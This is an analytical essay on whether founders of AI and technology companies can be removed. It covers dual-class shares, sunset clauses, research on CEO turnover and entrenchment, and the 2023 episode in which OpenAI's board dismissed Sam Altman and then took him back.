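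| Date on which the extra votes end | None | None | None |

Musk's remarks about being thrown out "if I go crazy" were about Tesla, and he made no such promise at SpaceX. But he was free to set the rules at SpaceX, and he chose ones that made him irremovable.

### A founder's vision and a founder's incentives

Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani give the best-developed defence of founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). An entrepreneur may have a plan that she expects to earn unusually high returns but cannot prove this to investors, either because she cannot convey her evidence or because they judge it differently. If investors can dismiss her, they may do so during a bad year and lose returns they would have shared. Control lets her carry the plan through. Their example is Henry Ford, who fell out with the backers of his early companies because they wanted cars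 to sell while he wanted to keep improving the design. He succeeded only later, at a company he eventually controlled.

On this view, investors need protection against a founder who takes money out of the company for herself, and courts can provide it, but investors should not get a say over strategy. They know the terms when they buy, and if they dislike them, they can pay less for the shares or buy something else.

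In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel accept that a founder may be the best person to lead a company when it lists, but they object to share structures that keep the founder in control forever, because skills go out of date, markets change and people age. They point to Sumner Redstone, who at 92 still controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS while a lawsuit disputed his mental competence. Snap's founders were in their twenties when it listed and could keep control for half a century.

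Founders also have little incentive to give up control when it stops being useful, and even less as they sell shares. Suppose a change of leadership would add *G* to a company's value but take away private benefits worth *B* to the founder, such as status, influence or the pleasure of being in charge. A founder who owns a fraction *a* of the equity gains *aG* from the change, so he agrees only if *G* is greater than *B*/*a*. If *B* is $1 billion, a founder with half the equity blocks changes worth less than $2 billion, and one with 5% blocks changes worth less than $20 billion. Blocking a change can be rational for him even when it does a great deal of damage, because the company's other owners bear most of the loss.

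Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. If he withholds a profitable model because it is dangerous, he personally loses about two cents of each dollar that shareholders lose. He would bear the same small share of the losses if he recklessly pursued some non-financial goal, so the share structure doesn't indicate whether to expect caution or recklessness.

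Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that the extra votes expire after a fixed period, perhaps ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them. A founder whose plan still looked good would presumably win that vote. Goshen, who opposed compulsory sunset clauses in a 2019 essay, replies that the right period differs between companies and that nobody can know it in advance. A deeper difficulty is that the case for founder control rested on outsiders being unable to judge the plan, yet this vote would require them to judge it. Whether that objection is fatal depends on how long a plan can reasonably go without producing evidence. Investors ought to be able to learn something from ten years of results, even about an eccentric strategy.

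Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon also worry, in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), that a founder may behave worse as the end date approaches, by rushing projects or arranging a sale while he still controls the terms. They think it makes more sense for control to end with an event, such as the founder's departure.

This debate is about returns to shareholders. Investors accepted the terms and paid a lower price, which partly justifies the arrangement for them, but people outside the company who could be harmed by its AI systems neither agreed to the terms nor got a discount. A structure could be fair to SpaceX's investors and still leave no one able to dismiss Musk on behalf of everyone else.

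### Which sunsets a founder can avoid

A sunset clause is hardest to escape when it ends the extra votes on a set date. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk and his board a few days before SpaceX listed, asked for one share, one vote, or at least a sunset. The council, which represents pension funds and other large investors, wants extra votes to end within seven years of a listing unless every class of shareholders votes to extend them. SpaceX listed without a sunset. Groupon set a date for its extra votes to end, and they ended on schedule in October 2016, five years after it went public.

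A founder whose extra votes end on a set date may be able to change the clause that ends them. If a majority of all votes can amend the clause, and he holds that majority, he can extend his extra votes the year before they expire. The council's requirement that each class of shares agree would prevent this. A founder might also use his last years of control to put other defences in place, such as a classified board or a contract that makes his dismissal subject to his consent. Facebook's 2012 prospectus provided in advance that once Class B shares fell below half the votes, the board would become classified and shareholders could remove directors only for cause.

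With a sunset by ownership level, the extra votes end when the founder's holding, or the whole supervoting class, drops below a set fraction. Yelp's ended this way in 2016, when its Class B shares fell below 10% of the total. The clause is meant to stop founders from keeping control with a tiny stake, but outsiders cannot trigger it. A founder who wants to keep control can decline to sell shares, and can often borrow against them if he needs cash. SpaceX's charter expressly lets Class B holders do this without losing their extra votes, provided they keep the right to vote the shares. Friendly directors can also grant the founder more stock.

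In 2020, the Class B shares of Jeff Green, founder of the advertising technology company The Trade Desk, were close to the 10% ownership trigger. The company proposed replacing the trigger with a date at the end of 2025, which would give him five more years of extra votes. A majority of the unaffiliated shareholders agreed, and the Court of Chancery dismissed a challenge in 2022. The outside shareholders had a real chance to refuse, but a founder with most of the votes and a less careful charter might not need their approval.

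Departure clauses end the extra votes when the founder leaves a named job. Their value depends on how they define leaving. A founder who hands the daily work to someone else and becomes executive chairman may not have "left", and a clause that covers resignation but not dismissal doesn't help a board that wants to dismiss him. Snap had no such clause when it listed, and it warned in its prospectus that the founders would keep their votes even if the company ended their employment. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Anthropic founders' special share ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. At least five founders would have to leave that company to trigger the clause.

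A founder can decide in advance what happens to his extra votes when he dies. Google's 2004 prospectus provided that a founder's Class B shares would become ordinary shares at his death, except that Page and Brin could each leave his votes to the other for nine months. SpaceX's charter has no such clause. Musk may pass his Class B shares to a spouse, an ex-spouse, parents, grandparents, siblings, descendants, or nieces and nephews, and the shares keep ten votes each. The clause that protects his jobs would end at his death, but his heirs could continue to choose most of the board.

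Incapacity is harder, because someone has to declare it. The founder may dispute the diagnosis, as Redstone's case showed, and others will probably notice his loss of judgment before he does. A workable clause would name the doctors or the court that decides. SpaceX's charter does not mention incapacity. If Musk became too ill to work, removing him would still require a majority of Class B, which would have to come from whoever had legal authority over his shares. Most of them are in a trust, and he is the trustee, so his successor as trustee would probably hold the only power to replace him.

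### Facebook's plan of 2016

In December 2015 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes, which would have ended his voting majority. On an earnings call on 27 April 2016, he credited founder control for Facebook's best decisions. The same day, the company announced a plan to create non-voting Class C shares and give every shareholder two of them for each share they already held. This would let him sell or donate the new shares and keep his voting shares.

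The plan would have reduced the stake that a sole holder of Class B needed to keep a majority of the votes from 9.1% of the company to about 3%. Two thirds of the equity would have been non-voting, so at ten votes a share the formula gives (1/3)/11.

Because Zuckerberg was on one side of the deal, Facebook's board had set up a special committee of three directors to negotiate with him: Susan Desmond-Hellmann, Erskine Bowles and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The main concession they obtained was a departure clause. The existing charter let him leave the company and keep his votes, but under the new one his Class B shares would become ordinary shares if he resigned voluntarily or the company dismissed him for cause. Facebook said that it would therefore not remain founder-controlled after it stopped being founder-led. The clause had an exception for a period in government office,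 subject to conditions about his shareholding or the approval of the independent directors.

The clause had two flaws as a way to remove him. It did not cover dismissal without cause, so he would have kept his voting majority if the board had fired him merely because it had lost confidence in his judgment. He could also have replaced the directors before they found cause. The clause would mainly have stopped him from leaving voluntarily and running Facebook from outside.

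Shareholders approved the plan at the annual meeting in June 2016 because of Zuckerberg's own votes. Most of the other shareholders voted against it. Several had already sued in the Court of Chancery, where the case went to Vice Chancellor Laster, and Facebook agreed to wait for the outcome. The plaintiffs argued that the committee had given away something very valuable for almost nothing. Their best evidence was a set of text messages that Bloomberg reported in December 2016. During a call between Zuckerberg and the committee, Andreessen had privately coached him on which arguments were working. "NOW WE'RE COOKING WITH GAS," he wrote. Facebook maintained that the committee had followed a thorough and fair process.

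The court never ruled on that, because the board dropped the plan at Zuckerberg's request in September 2017, days before the trial at which he was due to testify. He said the share price had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and still keep control "for 20 years or more". Facebook had spent over $20 million on its defence and paid the plaintiffs' lawyers more than $68 million. A union pension fund then sued to make the directors repay the money, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the suit in 2021 because the fund had not first asked the board to bring the claim.

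The plaintiffs won what they asked for, since Zuckerberg cannot sell down to 3% and keep control. But the departure clause was dropped with the Class C shares, so the old charter still applied, and it allowed him to resign and keep every vote.

The lawsuit is also a rare case of outsiders stopping a controlling founder. They stopped him from adding to his control, which is much easier than taking away the control he already has. In Texas, even blocking an increase might be difficult, because SpaceX requires shareholders to own 3% of the company before they can sue on its behalf, according to the Council of Institutional Investors.

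### What a founder gives up by accepting a sunset

Losing the extra votes would affect Musk and Zuckerberg differently. If every Meta share had one vote, Zuckerberg would have 13.5% of the votes. Removing him as a director by a majority of all votes would then require the support of about 58% of the other shares, which is demanding but possible. Musk owns about 46% of SpaceX's shares, counting the unvested ones, so with one vote per share, removing him by the same majority would require 93% of the other shares. Ending the extra votes would free SpaceX's board to dismiss him as chief executive, since the special clause lapses once no Class B shares remain. But he would still have about 46% of the votes when the directors who dismissed him next stood for election.

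If SpaceX had accepted a seven-year sunset clause, it would have taken effect in June 2033. A founder who agrees to such a clause makes no commitment to be removable before it takes effect. That may be reasonable for an ordinary company, but if the founder is right that AI will become enormously powerful within a few years, the most important decisions will be made while nobody can dismiss him.

An ownership clause gives outsiders even less, because the founder decides whether to sell. It limits how much he can sell while staying in charge, which has some value to investors, but it gives no overseer the power to dismiss him.

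A departure clause could do more if it covered every dismissal, with or without cause. The board's vote would then end both the founder's job and his extra votes, so he could not use those votes to elect a friendlier board and return. Resistance would be less likely to succeed, but the founder would have more reason to try it, because losing the job would also mean losing the votes. If the votes are worth another 200 to him in the first section's example, he resists when his chance of success is above 16%, instead of 37%. The clause helps only if it lowers his chance of success enough to outweigh his stronger motive, and that depends on whether he can influence the directors before they vote.

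SpaceX's charter lets the holders of a majority of Class B shares remove any Class B director without cause. They can act by written consent, without calling a meeting, so the founder could do this in an afternoon. A departure clause would make a founder removable only if enough directors depended on someone else for their seats. The founder would have to give up the power to choose a majority of the board, which no sunset clause at Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX now requires.

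## What studies find about entrenched founders and their replacement

Most founders of venture-backed start-ups eventually lose control of the board, because investors want seats in return for their money. These founders gradually become removable without having promised to be. *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) followed directors as they joined and left such boards. It found that entrepreneurs typically control the board when it forms. After the second round of financing, the median board gains an independent director with the tie-breaking vote, and at later stages venture capitalists take control.

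Founders can negotiate better terms when investors are keen to back them. Aggarwal, Eldar and two co-authors found that founders with more bargaining power had a larger gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity when their companies listed. Their companies were also less likely to have a sunset clause. The same team's summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021), links founders' bargaining power to cloud computing, which from 2006 cut new companies' costs and so their need for investors. This account only partly fits AI developers. They need more outside money than almost any earlier start-up, but investors have competed to supply it.

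### What founders give up to stay in control

*The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) used surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups from 2005 to 2012. Wasserman gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. About half the companies answered more than once, so he could compare the same company across years, which rules out the effect of constant differences between companies.

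He reports that each extra point goes with a valuation 17.1% lower in that comparison and 22.0% lower across all the responses. These percentages slightly overstate the fall. His regressions use the natural logarithm of value, with coefficients of −0.158 and −0.199. The smaller coefficient means that one more point multiplies the valuation by *e*^−0.158, or about 0.854, a fall of 14.6%. The larger gives a fall of 18.0%. On the smaller estimate, a company whose founder keeps both the job and the board would be worth about 27% less than one whose founder has given up both.

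The main weakness of Wasserman's study is that causation could run either way. Giving up control may attract better managers and investors, who make the company more valuable. But a company that is already doing well also attracts venture capitalists, who then ask for board seats. Wasserman acknowledges that his tests do not settle the direction. Also, only 10% to 20% of the invited companies responded each year.

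He expected the trade-off to be stronger in industries that need a lot of capital, as AI does, but found no significant difference. The trade-off was stronger in start-ups at least three years old.

One founder in the article, Lew Cirne, gave investors three of the five board seats at his software company, Wily Technology. They replaced him with a new chief executive, who sold the company for $375 million in 2006. Cirne said he could never have achieved this himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his dismissal. Although the dismissal had made him rich, he tried to avoid another at his next company, New Relic, by keeping control of the board and paying the early costs himself for as long as he could.

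### How often boards dismiss a chief executive

A board with the power to dismiss a chief executive may not use it. Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, examined whether boards dismiss too few chief executives. He used newspaper reports to decide which departures from large American companies between 1970 and 2006 were dismissals, and found that boards dismissed about 2% of chief executives a year.

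To judge whether 2% is low, Taylor built a model of a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is. Each year the board either keeps that person or pays the cost of a dismissal and hires someone whose ability it does not know. He then estimated how large that cost would have to seem to boards for them to dismiss as rarely as they do. In his summary, he puts it at $200 million or more. Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, gives his average estimate as about $1.3 billion, of which only $300 million is a real cost to the company, such as severance and disruption. Taylor attributes the rest to entrenchment, including the stress of a dismissal for directors and the loss of a friend or ally. His model predicts that without entrenchment, boards would dismiss about 13% of chief executives a year and companies would be worth 3% more.

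Taylor measures entrenchment as whatever slowness to act by boards his model doesn't otherwise explain, so his estimate includes any other causes of delay that the model leaves out. The estimate also varies widely between groups of companies. He found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500, perhaps because directors there have public reputations to protect. That is mildly encouraging for AI companies, whose boards get plenty of attention, but we can infer little from it about a board that the founder elects.

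Shareholders may also accept some entrenchment in advance to attract a talented person. Taylor notes that a dismissed chief executive who goes on to run another company usually runs one that is 90% smaller. This makes staying more valuable even to someone with no mission to protect, who is then more likely to meet the first section's condition for resisting removal.

Counting only dismissals misses chief executives who resign because they expect to be fired. Jenter and Lewellen therefore ignored the official reasons for a departure and asked whether it would have happened if the company had done well (*Performance-induced CEO turnover*, 2020). Their main sample covers 2,977 listed American companies and 2,727 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2011.

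They ranked companies by share returns over about three years, adjusted for industry and volatility. They assumed that departures in the best-performing tenth had nothing to do with poor performance. If *H* is the departure rate in that group and *T* the rate at some lower level of performance, the chance of a departure caused by performance is

(*T* − *H*) / (1 − *H*)

Each year, 7.69% of chief executives left in the best-performing tenth of companies, and 18.73% left in the worst. Using the formula, the estimated rate of performance-related departures is 12.0% a year in the worst tenth. The average across all companies is 4.4% a year, or 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even in the best tenth, puts that share at 55%. The usual way of identifying dismissals, which relies on press reports and the person's age, finds only 2.8% a year.

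By the usual count, boards force founders out less often than other chief executives, but Jenter and Lewellen found that founders leave after poor returns at least as often as the others do. Founders rarely leave for reasons unrelated to performance. They suggest that founders may seldom want to retire when the company is doing well, or that boards find it hard to remove them for anything except a poor share price. If the second explanation is right, a board may struggle to dismiss a successful AI founder for being reckless.

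Jenter and Lewellen's results on corporate misconduct support the same conclusion. Scandals led to many more departures, but the increase was entirely in departures that poor performance helped to cause. After a scandal, boards still seem to need a fall in the share price before they remove an executive, but a smaller one. However, the method cannot distinguish a board's decision from an executive's own, so some of these executives may have quit.

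### What replacing a founder does

Start-ups that replace a founder do worse, on average, than those that don't. This is weak evidence that replacement harms a start-up, because investors are more likely to replace the founder of a company in trouble. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, looked for something that made replacement easier or harder but had no other connection with a start-up's prospects.

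Ewens and Marx used changes in state laws on non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving a company to work for a competitor. Fourteen American states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce. When a state made enforcement easier, experienced executives found it harder to move and start-ups replaced fewer founders, while start-ups replaced more founders when a state made enforcement harder. This let Ewens and Marx compare start-ups using only the differences in replacement that came from the law, a method economists call instrumental variables.

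The study covered 11,929 venture-backed start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008, about 15% of which had replaced at least one founder. The law-based comparison reversed the result of an ordinary regression. In one version, printed in the paper's internet appendix, the ordinary regression links replacement to a 6-percentage-point lower chance of a stock-market listing or an attractive sale, while the law-based estimate is a 42-point higher chance. The law-based estimate has a standard error of 16 points, so its 95% range runs from about 11 to 73 points, which makes its direction much more believable than its size.

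The method assumes that the laws affected start-ups only by changing who was available to replace a founder. That is debatable, since the same laws also make it easier or harder to hire engineers. Ewens and Marx checked for other effects and found no clear link between the legal changes and either the number of listings and acquisitions in a state or the growth of start-ups' workforces. Ewens advised and invested in the firm that supplied the data.

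Even if the assumption holds, the estimate applies to start-ups that replaced a founder because a good successor was available. A board cannot use it to predict the effect of dismissing a founder in an emergency, before it has started looking for a successor.

Almost 40% of the replaced founders stayed at the company in another role, but Ewens and Marx found that replacement seemed to help more when the founder left. This fits the earlier point that a founder who loses only the executive job can still try to get it back, although they did not test that explanation.

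Who leads the replacement may also matter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) summarises research by Annamaria Conti and Stuart Graham, who found that start-ups performed better after prominent investors led a replacement. Prominent investors can also recruit better successors, so their judgment about whom to dismiss may explain only part of this result.

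Results from Denmark are more mixed. In *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, Jing Chen and Peter Thompson studied 4,172 start-ups and argued that owners are most likely to replace founders at the worst and the best companies. Firms that replaced the founder failed much more often, but the survivors grew considerably faster. Chen and Thompson had no legal change to help them separate the effects of replacement from differences between the firms that chose it, so some of the failed firms would probably have failed anyway. If replacement does make both failure and fast growth more likely, a venture capitalist with thirty companies can accept that risk more easily than the employees of one company.

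Other researchers have used premature deaths, which remove people from companies more or less at random. One study, summarized in NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms*, compared 25,000 start-ups that lost a founder or early employee this way with as many similar firms that did not. The start-ups that lost someone had 15% lower employment and 31% lower revenue, and some of the harm lasted at least a decade. A later version of the work, *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023), found that the death of an employee who had joined in the first year also did lasting damage, while the death of one who had joined later had only a small and temporary effect.

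New leadership does not necessarily bring new direction. Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded* describes a study by Minjae Kim and Danny Kim of 33,000 start-ups, using census data from 1990 to 2015. They counted a company as changing direction if it moved to another location or industry, a crude but objective measure. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* reports that start-ups were about 50% less likely to change after a founder's death. Danny Kim concluded that investors should not treat dismissing a founder as an automatic remedy.

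These findings are compatible with those of Ewens and Marx. A death removes a founder whether or not the company needs a change, and with no successor prepared, whereas investors choose whom to replace and when, and often have a successor in mind. An overseer who wants a dismissal to be more like a replacement by investors should keep a credible successor ready, which is hard to do without the chief executive noticing.

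The most recent study, *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), is a US Census Bureau working paper that also uses founders' deaths. It reports that more employees leave after a founder does, and that this effect is stronger in older and larger start-ups and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. A founder may therefore become harder to replace over time even if the legal rules stay the same.

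### What entrenchment does to a company's value

The best-known measure of entrenchment at listed companies comes from Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell's *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009). They gave companies one point for each of six protections:

- a classified board
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- a supermajority requirement for mergers
- a supermajority requirement for charter amendments
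- a poison pill, which lets a board dilute the holding of a hostile bidder
- golden parachutes, which are payments to executives if the company changes hands

Among large American companies between 1990 and 2003, those with more points had lower market values relative to their assets, and their shares earned lower returns. The protections may not have caused these poor results, since managers of weak companies have more reason to want protection. In later work, Bebchuk, Cohen and Charles Wang found that the link with lower value remained in the 2000s but the link with returns disappeared, probably because investors had learned to price in the protections.

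The index leaves out dual-class companies, on the grounds that extra votes protect insiders far more than any of the six provisions. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied those companies in *Extreme Governance* (2010), using a nearly complete list of American ones from the mid-1990s to 2002. Because insiders there hold different shares of the votes and of the equity, the paper could estimate the effect of each. Companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity, and less when they held more of the votes. To account for which companies choose a dual-class structure, the paper also used characteristics that predict that choice but should not affect value directly, such as being named after a person. Those estimates had the same direction but were much less certain.

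In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie examined how shareholders might lose value, using a sample from the same period. As the gap between insiders' votes and their equity widened, chief executives earned more and made more acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. Investors also valued each dollar of the company's cash less, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it. These results are what one would expect if insiders bear only a small part of the losses from their decisions. But founders and families choose how large a gap to keep, and those who choose a large one may differ in other ways.

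The effect seems to depend on the company's age. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones from the time of listing. The dual-class companies started with higher valuations, but on average this advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely reached a similar conclusion in *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019) and found that older dual-class companies also fell behind in profit margins, innovation and productivity. Both comparisons are harder to interpret for older companies, because some dual-class companies are taken over and others drop the dual-class structure, so those that remain may be unusual.

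In a 2018 speech, Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared the valuations of dual-class companies with and without sunsets. His staff had examined 157 dual-class listings over fifteen years. Two years after listing, the two groups had similar valuations. After seven or more years, companies whose extra votes could last forever traded at a large discount to those with a sunset. Few companies in the sample were that old, so a handful could account for much of the difference. If founders with the most promising companies can refuse a sunset, as Aggarwal and Eldar's findings suggest, selection might be expected to favor the companies without one, contrary to Jackson's result.

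### The evidence in favour of founder control

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has tracked American listings since 1980. In 2025, 37 of 90 newly listed companies (41%) had more than one class of shares, compared with about 7% in 2000. Among the technology companies listed in 2025, 15 of 31 did. His tables also give the best simple evidence for the founders' side. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) reports what investors earned over three years if they bought at the end of the first day's trading.

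| Listings, 1980–2024 | Companies | Average three-year return | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, several classes | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, one class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, several classes | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, one class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

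Relative to similar older companies, technology companies with several classes of shares did 21 points better than those with one class. In other industries, the difference was less than 2 points. The technology figures are evidence against the claim that founder control always destroys value.

The figures do not show that extra votes caused the higher returns. Aggarwal, Eldar and their co-authors found that founder control is more common at young companies with valuable patents. Such companies might have done well under any share structure. A few very large gains can also greatly raise an average across 309 companies, and Ritter's tables do not give medians or margins of error. The tables do not separate founder-controlled companies from others with several classes of shares either.

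Returns also measure something different from valuations. If investors expect founder control to cost them money, they pay less for the shares at the start, so their later returns can still be good. Ritter follows companies for only three years, well within the period when Cremers and his colleagues found that dual-class companies still had an advantage. Both results could be right, in which case a founder's extra votes would help a company for a few years and hurt it later.

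### How far the results apply to AI companies

Nearly all these studies measure a company's value to shareholders, its sales or its number of employees. None measures harm to people outside the company. If an entrenched founder held back a profitable but dangerous model, the share price would fall, and researchers would count the loss as a cost of entrenchment. A founder who released the model and was lucky enough to cause no harm would look like a success. The work of Masulis and his colleagues is perhaps the most relevant, because it suggests that insiders are more careless with money when others bear most of the loss. They may also be more careless with other people's safety, but nobody has tested this.

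Selection is another problem, which Ewens and Marx only partly solved. Their method accounts for investors' tendency to replace founders at troubled companies. But it cannot show what would happen if a founder whom nobody could replace were removed, because a change in the supply of executives does not affect whether that founder stays. Founders who accept removal may also be more confident of their performance, more willing to listen, or in greater need of money. If a law forced Musk to accept it at SpaceX, the result might therefore differ from what happened to those founders.

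The research on dual-class companies is hard to apply to Anthropic. Its founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Lichtenberg reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and his figures imply that all seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. Once they have given away 80% of that stake, as they have pledged, they would own about 2%. Based on Gompers, Ishii and Metrick's results, one would expect such a wide gap between votes and ownership to go with a lower valuation. But in the companies they studied, whoever held most of the votes normally chose the board, whereas a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors.

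Large AI developers are much larger than the start-ups in Wasserman's survey, where the median company had 26 employees and had raised $7 million. A new chief executive could meet everyone at a company that size in a day, and if it failed, its investors would have other companies. Large AI developers depend on a small number of researchers whom competitors are eager to hire. If the Census Bureau paper's finding about larger start-ups extends to companies of this size, more of these researchers would leave with a founder than a board would expect from the older studies of small firms.

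AI developers also depend on a few suppliers of chips and computing power, some of which are investors too. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic and hold shares in it that normally carry no votes, so they would have no formal say in dismissing its chief executive. They could still make a successor's first months easy or very difficult, and none of these studies measures how much a board should worry about that.

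## Why a lawful dismissal can fail: OpenAI, Uber and WeWork

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and used it on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving. Most details of the days in between come from testimony and private messages in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which he lost in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Nearly all the witnesses had a reputation or a financial stake to protect, and they contradict each other on several points.

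### A majority that had only just formed

The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's commercial business, so no shareholder could replace it. Its six members were Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chairman), Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

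For a long time, the board did not have the votes to remove Altman. Sutskever testified in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but thought it was not feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When Altman said in June 2023 that the board could fire him, it had always had the legal power to do so but had perhaps only recently gained the votes.

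The directors were also quarrelling about who should sit on the board. Altman suggested in an April 2023 email that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, according to Toner's deposition, which Heath quotes in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Toner thought the conflict fell short of the standard the board had agreed on, and suspected that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to lose a director who had begun to take oversight seriously. In October she co-published a paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She later said on a podcast that Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever disliked the paper too, and at one point supported her removal.

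*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, noted during the trial that Toner learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being badly informed. The directors found out that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund only after D'Angelo heard questions about it at a dinner. McCauley confirmed six incidents that had counted against Altman, including a test of GPT-4 in India without the required safety review and Altman's claim that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board.

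Much of the other evidence came from two senior staff members. At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He did not check it with the people it named. It included a story Murati had heard from a colleague about Altman's departure from an earlier job, but Sutskever never asked the colleague about it. Altman denies the central charge, and testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

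### From Thursday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed the document ending Altman's employment (Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Toner testified that they had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side and had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor (Field and Lopatto, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

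The board announced the decision on Friday, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It gave no example (OpenAI, 2023). Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was supposed to stay on as an executive; he resigned the same day. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he had no warning. He called the affair "amateur city" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

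Over the weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over running OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. In a public post quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner called this false. She denied having brought about the call and disputed that the others supported a merger. In her own testimony she called a merger an option worth considering among difficult ones. Both agree that the board discussed it, and Sutskever recalls that the idea failed very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

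OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with OpenAI's mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever remembers her putting it more bluntly. Her reading of the nonprofit's purpose was defensible, since an organisation founded to make AI benefit humanity need not preserve a company that it believes is doing the opposite. But it was a disastrous thing to tell people whose jobs were at stake, and the staff's letter quoted the remark against the board.

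By Sunday evening Murati was working for Altman's return. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, which according to Field show that she had already rehired him. The board announced that it stood by its decision to dismiss him, and it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. When Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, she answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors didn't care if everyone quit.

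That night Nadella offered Altman and Brockman jobs at Microsoft, leading a new unit, and on Monday the staff published their letter. They threatened to follow the two men unless the board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 signatures at first. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported 738 by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 from a staff of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023)). Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed, three days after it was announced.

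The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, initially without a board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The technology executive Bret Taylor joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer, and that its senior managers were clearly ready to run it without him.

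### What the review settled

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI released a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, that its public statement was accurate, and that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal. The firm also found that the directors had dismissed Altman on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting him respond. They had expected the dismissal to calm the company and did not foresee that it would destabilise it. The firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

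That last finding doesn't show that the dismissal was unlawful or unwise, because a board can dismiss a chief executive simply for lack of confidence in him, even when it isn't required to. The new board nevertheless used the review as grounds for full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

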